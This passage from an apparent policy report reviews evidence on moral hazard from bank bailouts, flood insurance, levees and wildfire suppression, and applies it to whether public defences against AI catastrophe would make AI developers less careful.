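- How much of the expected harm comes from accidents that developers could pay for. Researchers could compare estimates of the damage from different accidents with each company's assets and insurance.
- How much the chance of an accident rises when a developer's own loss falls by 1 percent. In the model, a rise of 1 percent cancels the benefit of defences against accidents the developer can pay for, while a rise of half a percent leaves some of it. Researchers have measured similar responses among banks and people living in flood zones, but nobody has done so for AI developers.
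- How much of the company's value its owners and lenders expect the government to save. The interest rates that lenders charge might reveal this, especially if they changed after officials spoke about supporting the industry.
- How well the defences work, and how well developers think they work. Realistic exercises could help with the first, and companies' internal risk assessments with the second.
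- How much care depends on competition. Researchers could check whether developers shorten their safety tests after a rival releases a better model, and whether they do the same after the government announces new defences.

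## Whether bank guarantees increased risk-taking

Economists have studied for decades how banks respond to the prospect of a rescue. Governments have rescued many banks, and economists can infer a lot about what investors expect from the daily prices of bank bonds and shares. Most of the evidence suggests that banks take more risk when they expect a rescue, although there is a serious argument that some guarantees make banks more careful.

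Lenders matter so much in this research because banks run mostly on borrowed money. In the late 1990s, the average German savings bank had capital worth only 4.3 percent of its assets. Depositors and other lenders provided the rest, so they would bear most of the loss if the bank lost heavily.

Lenders who expect a rescue charge a bank less interest and monitor it less closely, which makes risk-taking cheaper for the bank. The IMF (2014) pointed out in its *Global Financial Stability Report* that a protected bank may also borrow more, and may grow larger than is efficient because size makes a rescue more likely. Managers who hold stock options share in the resulting extra profits.

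### How interest rates reveal an expected rescue

Lenders charge a risky borrower extra interest, called a credit spread, because they might not get all their money back. The IMF expresses a bank's spread as:

credit spread = q × (pS + (1 − p)L)

Here q is the chance that the bank gets into distress, and p is the chance that the government then rescues it. Lenders lose a share S of their money if the government rescues the bank and a larger share L if it doesn't.

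Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of distress each year, and its lenders would then lose 60 percent of their money without a rescue and nothing with one. If lenders expect no rescue, the spread is 60 basis points (0.6 percentage points). If they see a 50 percent chance of a rescue, the spread is 30 basis points.

Researchers can observe the spread but not p, so they have to infer p from it. The obvious method, comparing what large and small banks pay, can be badly misleading. If the bank in the example responds to cheap borrowing by doubling its risk, its spread returns to 60 basis points. It then pays the same as a careful bank with no guarantee, so the guarantee seems worthless, even though lenders would charge 120 basis points without it.

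On this simple comparison, the largest American banks paid more to borrow than smaller ones for most of the decade before 2013, so some people claimed that the largest banks received no subsidy. But when the IMF compared them only with banks that had borrowed about as heavily, they paid less.

A better method uses the bank's share price to calculate what lenders would charge if a rescue were impossible. It assumes that shareholders lose everything when a bank fails, even if the government protects its lenders, so the share price reflects the chance of distress but not the chance of a rescue. Researchers compare the result with the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if the bank doesn't repay its debts. If the share price implies a spread of 100 basis points and the swaps cost only 40, lenders are counting on a 60 percent chance of a full rescue. This method understates the guarantee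 if shareholders also expect help, which some received in the 2008 crisis.

The IMF also used credit ratings, because rating agencies publish how much of a bank's rating comes from expected government support. The two methods gave these ranges for the largest banks:

| Region | Saving on borrowing costs in 2013 | Value to the largest global banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 15 basis points | $15 billion to $70 billion |
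| Japan | 25 to 60 basis points | $25 billion to $110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20 to 60 basis points | $20 billion to $110 billion |
| Euro area | 60 to 90 basis points | $90 billion to $300 billion |

The dollar figures are a rough guide, since different methods often give estimates that differ by a factor of three or more. Lenders do seem to respond to politicians, however. When President Obama presented his bank reform bill, the price of credit default swaps on the largest American banks rose, which suggests that investors thought a rescue had become less likely.

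Later research suggests that American guarantees have shrunk since the crisis. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu's *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025) estimates that before the crisis, investors in six large American banks saw only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let one of them fail without a bailout. That chance rose to about 10 percent afterwards and eventually to as much as 20 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025).

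The chance of a bailout remained high, at about 87 percent on average. But lenders to an insolvent bank lose money only if there is no bailout, so when the chance of no bailout rises from 5 percent to 13 percent, their expected loss becomes 2.6 times as large. This is close to what Berndt and her colleagues found for the banks' borrowing from professional investors, which became about 2.7 times as expensive for a given risk of insolvency.

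In *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, Falasconi (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different model. Large American banks' credit spreads were 34 basis points higher after 2010 than before 2008. Lower expectations of a bailout added 28 basis points and weaker finances added 18, while stricter capital rules subtracted 12. Banks also retreated from risky markets such as junk bonds over this period. Falasconi attributes the higher returns they demanded for holding risky assets about equally to tighter regulation and to lower expectations of a bailout.

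Not everyone agrees that the guarantee has shrunk. *What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us About the Too-Big-to-Fail Problem?* uses option prices to measure the risk of extreme losses at American banks. This risk rose after the crisis, except at the banks that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform of 2010, designated as systemically important. The paper suggests that the designation gave investors a list of banks the government considered too big to fail. Both views could be partly right, because lenders may expect larger losses than they did before 2008 but still think large banks are safer than small ones.

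### When German savings banks lost their guarantee

To test whether guarantees make banks take more risk, researchers look for cases in which a guarantee changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' risk-taking. Comparing rescued banks with others doesn't isolate the effect of a guarantee, because the rescued banks were already in trouble. Cheap loans to a bank show that lenders expect a rescue, but not that the bank has started taking more risk.

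Germany's savings banks provide a test of whether guarantees increase risk-taking. Local governments own them, and they lend mainly to households and small firms in their own areas. Public guarantees protected them until July 2001, when the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees because they broke rules against state subsidies. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) studied 452 of these banks from 1996 to 2006. No financial crisis had caused the guarantees to end, and the banks were small enough that investors were unlikely to expect an implicit guarantee in place of the explicit one.

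The researchers used the accounts of 87,702 business customers to score each firm on figures such as its profits, sales and debts, with a higher score meaning a safer borrower. After the guarantee ended, the average borrower's score rose by 7.7 percent and the average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. Borrowers also paid 88 basis points more interest, even though they were safer. The banks had dropped some of their riskiest customers and become stricter about accepting new ones.

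The banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 changed the most, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged risk-taking. Investors reacted too. The average spread on savings banks' bonds rose from 45 to 51 basis points around the time of the decision, while spreads on other German banks' bonds hardly moved.

The increase in interest rates is the least certain of these results. In an earlier draft, also called *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, the estimate was 46 basis points, about half the later figure, although the other estimates were almost the same. The guarantee continued to cover most new debts until 2005, so the study largely measures how banks prepared for its removal.

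It is also unclear where the rejected borrowers went. Gropp and his colleagues compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks, which became riskier and lent more after 2001. That widens the measured difference between the two groups, but some of the savings banks' former customers may have borrowed from those other banks instead. If so, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the guarantee, and the banking system as a whole gained less safety than the savings banks did.

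The study doesn't show that the savings banks had been lending too much, either. German law requires them to give local firms easy access to credit, and some of the customers they dropped may have been worth the risk.

### Banks with a better chance of rescue

*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011) studied all 3,517 German banks that operated between 1995 and 2006. In an average year, about 8 percent were in distress. Most of these received new capital, and the rest merged with healthier banks.

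Dam and Koetter first estimated each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble. They used political and regional factors that they assumed would affect the decision to rescue a bank but not how much risk the bank took. For example, rescues were less common around state elections, apparently because voters disliked rescues, and more common in states that had often rescued banks before. Dam and Koetter then tested whether banks with a better chance of rescue were more likely to get into trouble.

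Banks that were more likely to be rescued were also more likely to become distressed. In an earlier version of the study, a two-standard-deviation increase in the chance of rescue, from about 38 percent to 89 percent, raised the chance of distress from 6.2 percent to 9.9 percent. In the published version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), the chance of distress rose from 6.6 percent to 9.4 percent.

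Dam and Koetter's estimate would be wrong if politics also affected risk directly, for instance because politicians pressed local banks to lend more before an election. In *The Political Economy of Bank Bailouts*, Bian, Haselmann and colleagues found no link between the electoral cycle and distress at German savings banks, which is some reassurance. But this result also counts slightly against Dam and Koetter's estimate, because if banks take less risk when a rescue is less likely, distress should be a little rarer around elections. Perhaps banks can't change their lending quickly enough for this to show up.

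Insurance funds run by the banks' own associations paid for these rescues, so the arrangement was more like Trout's proposed mutual for AI developers than a taxpayer bailout. For most of this period, savings banks paid flat contributions to their funds, regardless of risk. The German evidence therefore supports the worry that a mutual with a flat premium would make its members less careful.

In December 2003 the savings banks' association announced that, starting in 2006, contributions would depend on risk. Gropp and his colleagues found that the banks' borrowers became safer again in 2004–06. This may have been a response to the new contribution rules or a delayed reaction to losing the guarantee.

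Dam and Koetter also examined how supervisors could reduce moral hazard. Warnings had no effect. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, who could lose their jobs, reduced it, and penalties had a smaller effect.

### American banks that applied for federal money

In October 2008 the US Treasury began investing in banks to stabilise the financial system, and eventually put $205 billion into 707 firms. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) collected data on 521 publicly traded financial firms that were eligible for the money. Of these, 416 applied and the government approved 329. The study compared approved banks with rejected ones that had similar finances.

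Approved banks made riskier loans than rejected banks, but did not lend noticeably more. Compared with rejected banks, they became 4.9 percentage points more likely to grant mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income. They also bought riskier securities and held fewer safe ones, such as Treasury bonds.

Compared with rejected banks, approved banks' capital relative to their assets rose by 13.6 percent because of the government's money, so they looked safer to regulators, but their risk of default rose by 21.4 percent. Regulators' ratios did not reflect the added risk because most of it came from banks replacing safer mortgages with riskier ones in the same asset category. A fee for AI developers based only on computing power would similarly fail to reflect a switch to riskier projects that used the same amount of computing power.

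Approved banks that never received the money increased their risk about as much as those that did. This suggests that approval itself encouraged risk-taking, perhaps because banks took it as a sign that the government would probably save them again. If so, an AI developer might also respond to an official signal of support long before it received any money.

But the government did not choose banks at random, and it may have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. To address this, Duchin and Sosyura used banks' local ties to members of the congressional committees that oversee finance, which could affect approval for reasons unrelated to a bank's health. The results were similar. This method works only if those ties did not affect risk in some other way, which is hard to prove.

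The study also leaves out the 17 largest firms, the ones people usually mean by "too big to fail", although Duchin and Sosyura report that including them makes little difference. It covers only the crisis and the short period after it, so it can't show how long the effect lasted. According to Esade's *Risky business*, a later study by Del Viva and colleagues covers 1980 to 2014 and also concludes that bailouts encouraged risk-taking.

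### How a guarantee can make a bank more careful

A bank that expects many profitable years has a lot to lose by failing. A guarantee can make its future more valuable by lowering its borrowing costs and making it more likely to survive. Losing a guarantee has the opposite effect. Christa Hainz, an economist at Germany's ifo Institute, studied the larger regional banks that lost their guarantees in the same 2001 decision as the savings banks. Their credit ratings fell, their borrowing costs rose and their future business became less valuable.

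Whether the extra value makes a bank more careful depends on what the guarantee covers. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, showed that a central bank can reduce risk-taking if it commits in advance to rescuing banks only in certain circumstances, such as after a national economic shock.

Suppose a bank earns $1 billion a year. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a recession will destroy it and a 4 percent chance that its own bad loans will. Checking borrowers more carefully would cost $150 million a year and cut the chance of failure from bad loans to 2 percent. The bank's value to its owners is roughly its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate, say 5 percent, and its yearly chance of failure.

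| Guarantee | Value if careless | Value if careful |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Against recessions only | $11.1 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Against recessions and bad loans | $20 billion | $17 billion |

Without a guarantee, the bank will probably fail before the extra checks pay off. If the government would rescue it only in a recession, the bank can expect to survive longer, so it makes the checks. If the government would also rescue it from its own bad loans, the checks cost the bank money without benefiting it, so it stops making them.

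Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014) make a related argument about contagion in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*. A bank has less reason to be prudent if other banks' failures may bring it down anyway. Bailouts that protect it from those failures can therefore make it more careful, provided that it doesn't gain too much from being bailed out itself.

The German savings banks allow a fairly direct test of these ideas. They took less risk after losing the guarantee, when they should have taken more if the value of their future business had been the stronger influence. The American results also favour moral hazard, which is more surprising because the rescues followed a national shock, when help is in theory most likely to encourage caution. But neither guarantee was limited to events outside the banks' control, so these studies don't rule out a benefit from a more carefully designed guarantee.

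Gropp and colleagues note that guarantees can also affect banks that don't have them. A protected bank can borrow cheaply and undercut its competitors. As their profits shrink, the competitors have less to lose and may take more risk. In an earlier study of banks in many rich countries, Reint Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found that competitors of protected banks took more risk. They found no evidence that the protected banks did, except for state-owned ones.

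That exception fits the savings banks, but the main finding is hard to reconcile with Dam and Koetter's results, since local governments owned only about a fifth of German banks. The other German banks also became riskier after the savings banks lost their guarantee, though this theory would predict that they became safer. The recession of 2002 and 2003 may explain the increase in risk. The evidence that guarantees increase risk somewhere in the banking system is stronger than the evidence about which banks take it.

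### How much of this applies to AI developers

The effect through lenders arises only when a company has large debts. When JPMorgan Chase bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008 with government support, the deal protected Bear Stearns's lenders but nearly wiped out its shareholders. The owners of an AI developer with no debt would gain almost nothing from a rescue like that.

A developer that borrows heavily is more like a bank. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of their money after a catastrophic accident. As in the earlier example, extra testing would cost $60 million and cut the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, in this case each year. If nobody expected a rescue, the tests would reduce the lenders' expected losses by $120 million a year, and they could lower the developer's interest rate by more than enough to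 cover the cost. If they thought a rescue was 80 percent likely, the tests would be worth only $24 million a year to them, and the developer would probably skip them.

However, this assumes that lenders understand the tests and set their rates accordingly. Checking whether a bank's borrowers can repay is ordinary financial work, but a data center's lenders will probably worry more about whether customers will pay for the computing than about whether a model could help start a pandemic. If lenders wouldn't have rewarded safety testing, the prospect of a rescue doesn't remove an incentive to test. It could still make data centers cheaper to finance and so speed up development.

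The IMF's methods would be hard to apply to a company like Alphabet, whose many other businesses help repay its debts, or to a private developer, which has no share price.

Other effects of bank guarantees don't depend on debt. If investors expected the government to save one favoured developer, that developer could raise money cheaply and put pressure on its competitors, who might then cut their safety testing. But the argument about contagion is a reason to think some public defences could make developers more careful. A careful developer could still lose its business if a competitor's accident led to a ban on the whole industry. Defences that contained the accident would make the careful developer's future more secure, which would give it more reason to protect that future.

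The German results also give a rough idea of how strongly companies might respond. When the chance of rescue rises from 38 percent to 89 percent, the chance that a bank in trouble gets no help falls from 62 percent to 11 percent. Dam and Koetter's two versions imply that distress becomes 42 to 60 percent more likely. That is a rise of about 0.2 to 0.3 percent in the likelihood of distress for each 1 percent fall in the chance of getting no help.

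If AI developers responded to a fall in their own losses as banks did, defences that halved the damage from accidents they could pay for would still cut the expected harm by about 40 percent. Developers might respond more strongly than banks, because banks have supervisors who can dismiss their managers, or more weakly if competition matters more to them.

None of these studies examines public spending that protects bystanders while letting the company fail, so they are much better evidence about bailing out an AI developer than about securing a power grid. Recent American experience suggests that protecting bystanders can make a bailout less likely. The Dodd-Frank Act created new ways to close a large bank and make its creditors bear the losses, and investors' expectations of a bailout fell after the crisis. Similarly, if public defences made an AI accident less damaging to everyone else,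 the government might find it easier to let the responsible developer go bankrupt.

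## Whether flood insurance, levees and disaster relief increased exposure

Floods and wildfires are a closer comparison for public resilience against AI catastrophe than bank rescues, because governments build levees and send fire crews as well as paying for damage. Subsidised insurance pays part of a household's losses in return for a premium too low to cover the risk. Disaster relief comes after the event and is often free. Levees and fire crews are the closest match to public resilience against AI catastrophe because they reduce the damage.

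Households can respond to any of this help by skipping precautions, such as waterproofing the walls of their current homes, or by choosing to live somewhere more dangerous. The evidence that public help affects where people live is stronger than the evidence that it leads them to skip precautions.

### Cheap insurance and the choice of where to live

Private flood insurance nearly disappeared in the United States after the Mississippi flood of 1927. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, and it became the main source of flood insurance for American households. According to the R Street Institute (2020), a free-market think tank, the program insured many properties that private companies would have refused, often at rates too low to cover the expected claims.

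The government kept premiums low partly to persuade people to buy the insurance. Owners of houses built before officials had mapped the local flood risk paid subsidised rates, and some owners kept their old rates after a new map put them in a more dangerous zone. Congress voted in 2012 to phase out many of these discounts over five years, but two years later it slowed the increases. Premiums also depended on broad zones, so two neighbours could pay similar amounts even if one was much more likely to flood. (A newer pricing system, Risk Rating 2.0, looks at each property separately.)

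Suppose floods cause an average of $5,000 of damage a year to a house by the river and $1,000 to a similar house on a hill. A family would pay up to an extra $3,000 a year to live by the river. If premiums match the average damage, insurance by the river costs $4,000 more, so the family chooses the hill. If the government charges only 40 percent of the average damage, the premiums are $2,000 and $400. Insurance by the river now costs $1,600 more, so the family moves there, and taxpayers cover $3,000 of its expected losses each year.

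Peralta and Scott (2023), in *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?*, used delays in the government's map-making to test whether flood insurance draws people to riskier places. In the 1970s officials drew rough maps of thousands of flood-prone communities, whose residents could then buy a small amount of cover. They could buy much more once the government had drawn a detailed map and the community had joined the full program, but the detailed map sometimes took decades to arrive. Federal auditors complained in 1983 that officials had no consistent way of deciding which communities to map first. The order in which communities got full insurance therefore seems to have had little to do with how fast they were growing, which made the delays useful for research.

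Peralta and Scott used tax returns to track county populations from 1990 to 2011. They found that access to the full flood insurance program raised a county's population by 4 to 5 percent. The effect was larger in counties that flooded often, with each additional flood a year adding about 3.6 percent, and they found no clear effect where floods were very rare. Most of the increase came from residents who would otherwise have left, rather than from newcomers. They calculate that the program increased the number of people exposed to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans by 6.6 percent and to Hurricane Harvey in Houston by 14 percent.

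The study can't separate the effect of having insurance from that of the subsidy. Even accurately priced insurance could attract people to a floodplain by removing the fear of a ruinous loss. That wouldn't harm taxpayers, because the residents would be paying for the risk. Communities that refused to join the insurance program also risked losing federal disaster aid, so some people may have stayed for the aid rather than the insurance.

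The estimate is also surprisingly large. If a tenth of a county's residents lived on its floodplain, the floodplain's population would have to be about 50 percent larger to make the whole county's population 5 percent larger, assuming that nobody else changed their plans about where to live. The data cover whole counties, so they can't show whether that happened. When the researchers allowed each county to follow its own long-term trend, the estimate shrank, although they argue that this method removes part of the real effect.

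Mark Browne and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an earlier study of Florida. After communities joined the program, homebuilding rose by 50 to 70 percent in counties away from the coast but showed no clear change on the coast. The program requires communities to regulate building in flood zones, for example by making owners raise new houses above the expected water level. Browne and colleagues think the cost of meeting these rules on the coast offset the appeal of cheap insurance.

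Since about 2000, American developers have built fewer homes in floodplains than one would expect from the amount of land there, according to Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024). Rules may also help explain this trend. A subsidy for living somewhere dangerous therefore need not produce a building boom there, though developers might have built even fewer homes without it.

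### Whether insured households take fewer precautions

Insured households do not seem to protect their homes less than uninsured ones do. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017) found no moral hazard when they applied four statistical models to surveys from Germany and the United States (*Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*). In Germany, households with flood insurance had done more to protect their homes from floods than uninsured households. In the north-eastern and mid-Atlantic United States, insured households in the path of a hurricane were more likely than uninsured ones to protect their homes against the wind.

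Later surveys had similar results. *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data* (Hudson and Berghäuser, 2023) used repeated surveys of German households and again found no moral hazard overall. *Insights into the complementarity of natural disaster insurance purchases and risk reduction* used a survey of 2,976 Paris residents and found that people with comprehensive insurance were more likely to have adapted their homes to floods.

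These results are less reassuring than they look, because cautious people tend to buy insurance and also protect their homes. Suppose 60 percent of cautious households would flood-proof their homes without insurance but only 50 percent would with it, while 20 percent of careless households flood-proof theirs. If all the cautious households and none of the careless ones buy insurance, 50 percent of insured households will have flood-proofed their homes, compared with 20 percent of uninsured ones. The insured households will look more careful even though insurance made them less careful. The Wharton Risk Center's *Characteristics of Insurance Purchasers* (2017) reports that people buy flood insurance for peace of mind and because they value being prepared, so this kind of self-selection is likely.

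About six months after Hurricane Sandy flooded New York City in 2012, researchers telephoned 1,035 homeowners in flood-prone areas. Of these, 44 percent had flood insurance because their mortgage required it, 21 percent had bought it voluntarily and 33 percent had none. Both insured groups were more likely than the uninsured to have made lasting changes to their homes, such as using water-resistant materials or raising electrical equipment. The finding for homeowners who were required to buy insurance is better evidence of its effect, because they did not buy it out of caution. But they also lived in the most dangerous zones, so they had more reason to protect their homes.

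The New York survey did find signs of moral hazard in how people prepare when a flood is imminent. Insured homeowners were less likely to put up flood shields or move their belongings upstairs, after allowing for differences such as income and flood risk. An AI developer faces a similar last-minute decision about how quickly to shut down a misbehaving system.

Insurance may have had little effect on lasting precautions because it left homeowners with a lot to lose. The New Yorkers who had been compensated for past floods said the compensation covered only about 45 percent of their damage on average. In Florida, homeowners with high deductibles, who pay more of each loss themselves, were more likely to protect their homes against storms. Moral hazard in flood insurance might therefore be stronger if the cover were more generous.

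Flood insurance prices also gave New Yorkers little reason to take precautions. The program offered a discount for raising the whole house but not for cheaper measures. About 15 or 16 percent of both the insured and the uninsured had raised their homes, so the discount was probably too small to change many decisions.

### Grants, loans and the decision to insure

Disaster relief can affect behaviour even when no contract promises it. Floods account for nearly two-thirds of presidential disaster declarations in the United States (Wharton Risk Center, 2015), so researchers have many chances to observe this effect.

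Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, examined American flood insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011. They studied household grants from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, separately from low-interest government loans. A bad flood brings more aid and may also frighten people into buying insurance, so they used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of the grants from the effect of the flood.

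Grants reduced the average cover that households bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000, which was more than the average grant of $2,984 but only about 3 percent of their total cover. A household with $150,000 of cover would reduce it to about $145,500, and would notice the difference only if a flood nearly destroyed the house. An earlier brief, the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?*, estimated a much larger reduction of up to $6,000 for every $1,000 of the average grant, and found that larger grants had a larger effect. The small effect in the published study may therefore reflect how little FEMA usually pays.

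Loans had no consistent effect on insurance purchases. This makes sense because a household that has to repay a loan still bears most of its own loss. The same would be true of a developer that had to repay the government for an emergency response.

Kousky and colleagues found that grants did not affect how many households had insurance, probably because people who accept a grant must buy a policy. This requirement also helps explain why some research seems to show that relief encourages insurance. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found that the number of policies in a county rose by 5.2 percent the year after a federal payout. But according to *Disasters as learning experiences or disasters as policy opportunities*, the requirement accounts for most of the new policies bought after a hurricane. A hurricane increased overall purchases by 7.2 percent but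 voluntary purchases by only 1.5 percent.

Public money that does not go directly to households can have a larger effect. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flood Insurance Purchases*, studied federal grants for clearing debris and repairing public infrastructure. Counties that received more of this money ended up with a smaller share of households insured. The reason is unclear, but people who see the government repairing their town may expect it to help them too, and they don't have to buy flood insurance to benefit from the repairs.

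However, households that buy less insurance don't necessarily take more risk, and may even be more careful because they have more to lose. To find out whether relief makes households less careful, researchers have to look at what those households do to prevent damage. The New York homeowners who had received federal disaster aid were less likely to have insurance and less likely to have made lasting changes to their homes, although this could be because they had less money.

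Foreign aid may have a similar effect on governments. Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt studied 5,089 natural disasters that struck 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012, according to the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*. They concluded that past aid weakened recipient countries' incentive to protect themselves. A government that expects others to help it after an AI disaster might likewise spend less on its own defences.

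### What people built behind levees

The geographer Gilbert White argued in 1945 that the American government relied too much on levees and dams. He thought people who felt safe behind a levee would build more on the floodplain and lose more when a flood was too large for the levee to hold. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

For decades, the evidence that levees encourage building behind them came mostly from case studies. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect across the United States by combining a national levee database with annual land-use maps. After a levee went up, the built-up area behind it expanded 62 percent faster than before. Growth in the surrounding counties also accelerated, but only by 29 percent.

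The difference between these figures matters more than the 62 percent. If both areas had been growing by 10 square kilometres a year, the area behind the levee would now grow by 16.2 and the county by 12.9, so the protected area would be growing about a quarter faster than if it had kept pace with the county. Even that may overstate the levee's effect, because governments may build levees where they already expect a town to grow. A companion article, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, describes the result as an association and notes that the research measured the growth of towns rather than the risk of flood damage.

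The levee effect weakened over time and began to reverse in the late 1970s. Ding and colleagues credit new laws and regulations, including the flood insurance program and a 1977 presidential order on floodplain management. This fits Browne's explanation for the lack of a building boom on the Florida coast. The insurance program made it cheaper to live in floodplains but also restricted building there, and Congress later withheld federal insurance from some undeveloped coasts through the Coastal Barrier Resources Act. The timing suggests that the rules caused the reversal but doesn't prove it, because other things also changed in the 1970s.

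*Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) uses census data from 1940 onwards to compare neighbourhoods on either side of the boundaries of areas protected by levees that followed the Flood Control Act of 1936. House prices rose on the protected side, so people evidently valued the protection. But population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others, so a levee may make land more expensive without putting more people in danger.

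They also modelled how a city grows around its levees. In the model, people keep moving into the protected area for more than fifty years after a single investment, even if nobody maintains the levee. Residents benefit at first but suffer later as the levee decays. Something similar could happen with AI if companies came to rely on cyber defences that quickly went out of date.

The model also compares a government that can stick to a long-term plan with one that reconsiders in each period, a problem that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. The second government builds more levees and attracts three to four times as many people to the floodplain. These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on its assumptions about how people choose where to live.

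Levees can reduce total damage even when they encourage more building behind them. Suppose a levee reduces the average damage to each building by 90 percent, and the area behind it eventually has a quarter more buildings than it otherwise would. Total expected damage still falls by 87.5 percent. It would take ten times as many buildings to cancel out the benefit.

However, a flood that overwhelms the levee now destroys a quarter more buildings than it would have without the extra construction. *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management* (Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues, 2019) also warns that the levee effect is worst when levees fail. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a district on the Mississippi River system where levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk for a third of the homes behind them.

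Public defences against AI could have a similar weakness. If they dealt well with ordinary cyberattacks, hospitals and power companies might rely more heavily on AI and connect more of their equipment to it. Small disasters would be rarer, but an attack that got past the defences could do more damage than before.

Levees may also lead people to do less to protect their own homes. Richert, Erdlenbruch and Grelot surveyed people in flood-prone parts of France and found that those living behind dikes were less likely to have adapted their homes to floods. Some of this is sensible, since waterproofing a house is less useful if a dike keeps most of the water away. But this survey is the closest evidence here for the claim that public defences reduce private precautions, and it points in a different direction from the surveys of insured households.

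### Free firefighting and houses near forests

Fire crews resemble an emergency response to AI more closely than levees do, because the government pays for much of their work only when something goes wrong. Between 1985 and 2017, wildfires destroyed $51 billion of property in the United States, and federal agencies spent $43 billion fighting them without charging the homeowners they protected.

Baylis and Boomhower (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters*, estimated the value of this free protection by comparing the cost of fighting large fires that started in the same national forest but at different distances from the nearest house. After allowing for differences in weather, terrain and vegetation, they estimated that a fire that started within 5 kilometres of a house would have cost about 90 percent less to fight if there had been no houses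 within 40 kilometres. They got similar results when they looked only at fires started by lightning.

The researchers then divided the cost of protecting houses among 8.6 million homes in eleven western states. For half of these homes, expected future federal firefighting had a present value of less than $500. But for the 1 percent with the largest subsidies relative to their price, the subsidy was almost 20 percent of the home's value or more. It averaged 36 percent for about 11,000 homes in the most dangerous and thinly populated areas. *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (2023), the published version of the study, also found subsidies of more than 20 percent.

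Isolated homes get the largest subsidies because the first few houses in a forest add far more to the public cost of firefighting than the next few. A fire that threatens 300 homes costs about five times as much to fight as one with no homes nearby, while a fire that threatens more than 10,000 costs about six and a half times as much. Similarly, if society already needs emergency teams because of one dangerous AI model, a second model with the same abilities may add little to the cost, but a model with a new dangerous ability may require a new kind of defence.

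Baylis and Boomhower estimated that free firefighting increased development in fire-prone areas by about 2.5 percent overall and by up to 27 percent where the subsidy was largest. To get these figures, they assumed that a 1 percent increase in the cost of a home would reduce the number of homes by about 1 percent. They couldn't measure the extra building directly by comparing protected places with unprotected ones, because they knew of nowhere in the United States where nobody tries to save houses from wildfires.

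They didn't measure precautions either. Few homeowners in these areas clear the brush around their houses or install fire-resistant roofs, despite campaigns urging them to. Free firefighting may be one reason, and ignorance of the danger may be another. Local governments decide where people may build, but they also have less reason to require such measures because the federal government pays much of the cost of fighting the fires. Similarly, an American state might set lenient safety rules to attract AI companies if it expected the federal government to deal with any disaster.

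Free firefighting distorts homeowners' decisions even if they know nothing about it. An owner who has never thought about the cost of fire crews ignores it, and so does one who knows the exact cost but will never have to pay it. A fee would make both take the cost into account. Likewise, a developer that has never heard of the government's emergency teams will still take less care than it would if it had to pay for them. But whether the developer knows about the teams does affect whether it becomes less careful than it was before the government hired them.

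### Where to live and how far to push AI

Testing a finished model more thoroughly is like waterproofing a house, because it makes something already built safer. Deciding how powerful a model to build, or how soon to release it, is more like deciding whether to live on a floodplain, because it determines how much danger there is to guard against.

If developers behaved like the households in these studies, public defences would have more effect on how dangerous their models were and how soon they released them than on how well they tested each one. A company might test every model as thoroughly as before but build a more dangerous one, or release it six months earlier, because society seemed better prepared. A regulator that checked only whether companies still ran the usual tests could therefore miss most of the moral hazard.

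The response in the flood studies is moderate, and a similar response from AI developers would leave most of the benefit of public defences intact. But this comparison assumes that danger grows steadily, as it roughly does when people build more houses on a floodplain. AI may be different, because a slightly more capable model might help with an attack that earlier models couldn't help with at all. A small change in how much risk developers accept could then matter much more than a small change in where people build.

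Developers might also respond more quickly than homeowners. Moving house is expensive, and most of the effect that Peralta and Scott found came from people staying where they were. An AI company can change a release date in an afternoon. But homebuyers can look up their risk on an official flood map, and they pay attention to it. Bakkensen and Ma (2020) found that homes just inside a high-risk zone sell for 6.3 percent less than homes just outside it. No comparable map exists for AI, so developers have much less information for judging how far public defences have reduced the danger.

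### Whose property is at risk

The most important difference between floodplain residents and AI developers is that residents risk their own homes and lives, while developers mostly risk other people's. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* (2024) explains that lenders and taxpayers bear part of the loss when a mortgaged house floods, and the government-backed companies that support much of the mortgage market don't charge more for homes at greater risk of disaster. Not everyone chooses freely where to live, either. Bakkensen and Ma found that low-income and minority residents were more likely to end up in high-risk areas. But even insured homeowners suffer a good deal when their homes flood.

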